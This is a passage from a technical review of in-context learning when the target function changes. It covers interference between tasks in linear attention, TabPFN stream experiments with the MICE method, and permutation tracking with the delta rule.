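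Recovery from misleading linear examples also depended on the order of training. Networks that trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest. Those that trained on a random mixture throughout recovered least, and those that trained on linear functions first and then on a mixture came in between. The fastest networks did much worse when the switch went from quadratic to linear, so they were probably biased towards quadratic functions rather than better at detecting switches.

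When there were very few quadratic examples, a few linear ones lowered the error of the network that had trained on quadratic functions last. Rød and colleagues suggest that the linear examples made it predict smaller quadratic coefficients. If so, they acted like a ridge penalty, which is most useful when data are scarce.

### Interference between tasks in one prompt

Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, analyse prompts with a whole series of linear tasks, each with $M$ examples. Their model is one layer of linear attention with a causal mask, and its weights are suited to prompts with a single task. For the $t$-th task, the layer in effect uses the average of all the weight vectors so far. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and both $M$ and the training prompts are long, the expected error approaches

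$$\Big\lVert\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t}w_s-w_t\Big\rVert^2.$$

Unlike the term due to the limited number of examples, this term does not shrink as $M$ grows. If the tasks are unrelated and their weights have mean zero and equal variance, its average for task $t$ is $1-1/t$ times the error of always answering zero. That is 50% for the second task and 80% for the fifth, however many examples each task has.

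The layer's predictions for an old task also get worse, although its sum still includes every example. After two tasks, the first task's share of the average has fallen from all of it to half. Li and colleagues describe this kind of forgetting as reweighting rather than a loss of information. They measure it by how far the prediction for an old task moves between the end of that task and the end of the prompt.

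They conclude that the model forgets more when later tasks are similar to the old one, but their formula gives the opposite result for two tasks. With many examples, the prediction's expected squared change is $\lVert w_2-w_1\rVert^2/4$, which is zero if the tasks are identical and largest if their weights are opposite.

In a 12-layer transformer trained on linear functions, more examples per task always helped with the first task. For later tasks, the error could rise at first, peaking at around three examples per task, before it fell. Earlier tasks reduced the error if their weight vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the current task's, and increased it if the angle was large.

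Li and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model. Their prompts contained $M$ film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, followed by $M$ news items, each labelled with one of four topics. They compared the model's accuracy on each task in these prompts with its accuracy when the prompt contained only that task.

| Examples per task | News topics, alone | News topics, after reviews | Reviews, alone | Reviews, asked after the news items |
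|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.6% | 58.0% | 93.4% | 47.2% |
| 3 | 70.2% | 63.0% | 93.8% | 46.8% |
| 5 | 71.6% | 67.0% | 94.8% | 49.6% |
| 19 | 66.8% | 68.4% | 92.2% | 53.6% |

The reviews reduced accuracy on news topics, but the effect was gone at 19 examples per task. A layer that averages all tasks equally would not recover like this, so the language model must give more weight to the relevant examples.

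Accuracy on reviews falls more sharply, but the drop is harder to interpret. Reviews have only two possible labels, so random guessing would give about 50%. An accuracy of 47% may mean that the model could still judge reviews but sometimes used the wrong set of labels and answered with a news topic.

Li and colleagues prove their limits only for a single linear layer that weights all earlier examples equally, although they describe them as fundamental limits of learning by attention. Dudley's transformers, which had several layers and were trained on switches, could favour the relevant part of the prompt.

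### Functions that return

Discarding old pairs is wasteful if the function that produced them may come back. Old experience can become misleading and later useful again, as Run and Ding (2026) note in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of agents that learn from rewards within their context.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Recall or Relearn?*, using TabPFN on streams of labelled data. The network's weights stay fixed, and it predicts each batch of 100 rows from a context of at most 1,000 labelled rows. If the context always holds the latest rows, it can be full of examples of another function when an earlier one returns. On three standard test streams, accuracy in the first five batches after a return was between 17% and 51% with the latest rows, and at least 99% with stored rows from the returning function.

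Most of that loss can be avoided without storing anything. A method that empties the context whenever it detects a change reached 81% to 88% in the same test, because TabPFN needs only about 200 rows to relearn these functions. Storing rows helps more when relearning is slow. In synthetic tasks, the easiest functions took 50 rows to learn and the hardest took more than 1,000.

Wu and colleagues turn this into a formula. Suppose a function returns for five batches, and stored rows give an accuracy of 90%. A learner that starts from scratch reaches 60% after one batch of labels, then 70%, 78% and 84% after the next three. The stored rows are therefore more accurate by 30, 20, 12 and 6 percentage points on the last four batches, or 13.6 points on average over all five. This average counts no gain on the first batch, because its labels arrive only after the prediction and no method can yet tell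 which function is active. Learning curves measured beforehand correctly predicted which kinds of stream would benefit most.

Their method, MICE, keeps several stored contexts as well as windows of recent rows. TabPFN makes a prediction from each, and MICE combines them with weights

$$w_j\propto\exp(-10\,\ell_j),$$

where $\ell_j$ is the average log loss of the $j$-th context's predictions on the latest labelled batch. This is close to the average over switch points, with whole contexts as the rival explanations. For a batch of 100 rows, the weight is the probability of the labels raised to the power 0.1, so MICE reacts more cautiously than Bayes' rule would. If two contexts have losses of 0.2 and 0.7, it still gives the better one about 150 times as much weight. A second stage mixes the result with the prediction from the latest 1,000 rows, to limit the damage when the stored contexts do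 not help.

The controlled streams in the table keep the input distribution the same while the labels change, so similarity between inputs cannot show which function is active. The standard streams come from widely used synthetic data generators with recurring functions.

| Method | Controlled streams | Standard streams | Real streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 1,000 rows | 61.9% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
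| Empty the context at a detected change | 84.1% | 94.8% | 81.5% |
| MICE | 86.4% | 95.0% | 83.8% |

On the synthetic streams, removing misleading rows accounted for most of the improvement, and recalling old rows added a little more. On the real streams, emptying the context did more harm than good. This suggests that the discarded rows were still useful, because changes in the real streams were less complete or harder to detect. A simple window of 3,000 rows was more accurate than one version of MICE on 21 of the 29 real streams and took less than half the time. That version of MICE was still slightly more accurate on average because of a few streams with sharp changes.

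Each stored context also has to come from a single function. In one test, Wu and colleagues stored fixed segments of 500 rows. When the segments lined up with the changes, storing them raised accuracy by 3.1 points compared with emptying the context. When the segments were shifted by 200 rows and mixed two functions, storing them lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. MICE therefore monitors its error rate and starts a new segment where the rate changes.

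### Instructions that change the mapping

In all these tasks, new examples show what the function has become. A prompt can also change the function with an instruction, which Zuo and colleagues tested using permutation tracking. The prompt first assigns an item to each of $N$ positions, then lists pairs of positions whose items are swapped, and finally asks which item is at a given position.

Suppose positions 1, 2 and 3 hold A, B and C. The prompt swaps positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3. Position 3 now holds A, but the only stored pair with the key 3 has the value C. Reweighting the pairs by age or by similarity to the key 3 would not single out A. The model has to trace the item at position 3 back through the swaps, to position 2 and then to position 1.

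Local linear attention was only about as accurate as softmax attention on this task, although it did better in the regression tests. Zuo and colleagues relate this to a known limit on how well transformers with a fixed number of layers can follow arbitrarily long chains of updates. Local linear attention should have the same limit because it adds only a fixed number of parallel operations. But the limit concerns growing sequences, so it does not determine accuracy at the sizes tested, which were at most 96 positions and 32 swaps.

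A model can also answer many of the queries correctly while ignoring the instructions. There were between a sixth and a third as many swaps as positions. If the positions for swaps and queries are chosen at random, about 60% of the queried positions are never swapped, and a plain lookup of the original assignment gives the right answer for those.

The delta rule can carry out a swap exactly if it uses the step size of 2 that an earlier section found hard to explain as regression. Let the columns of $M$ be the items at each position, and let $e_i$ be the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. To swap positions 1 and 2, the layer writes the value 0 with the key $k=(e_1-e_2)/\sqrt2$:

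$$M_t=M_{t-1}-2\,M_{t-1}kk^\top.$$

This exchanges the first two columns and leaves the others unchanged.
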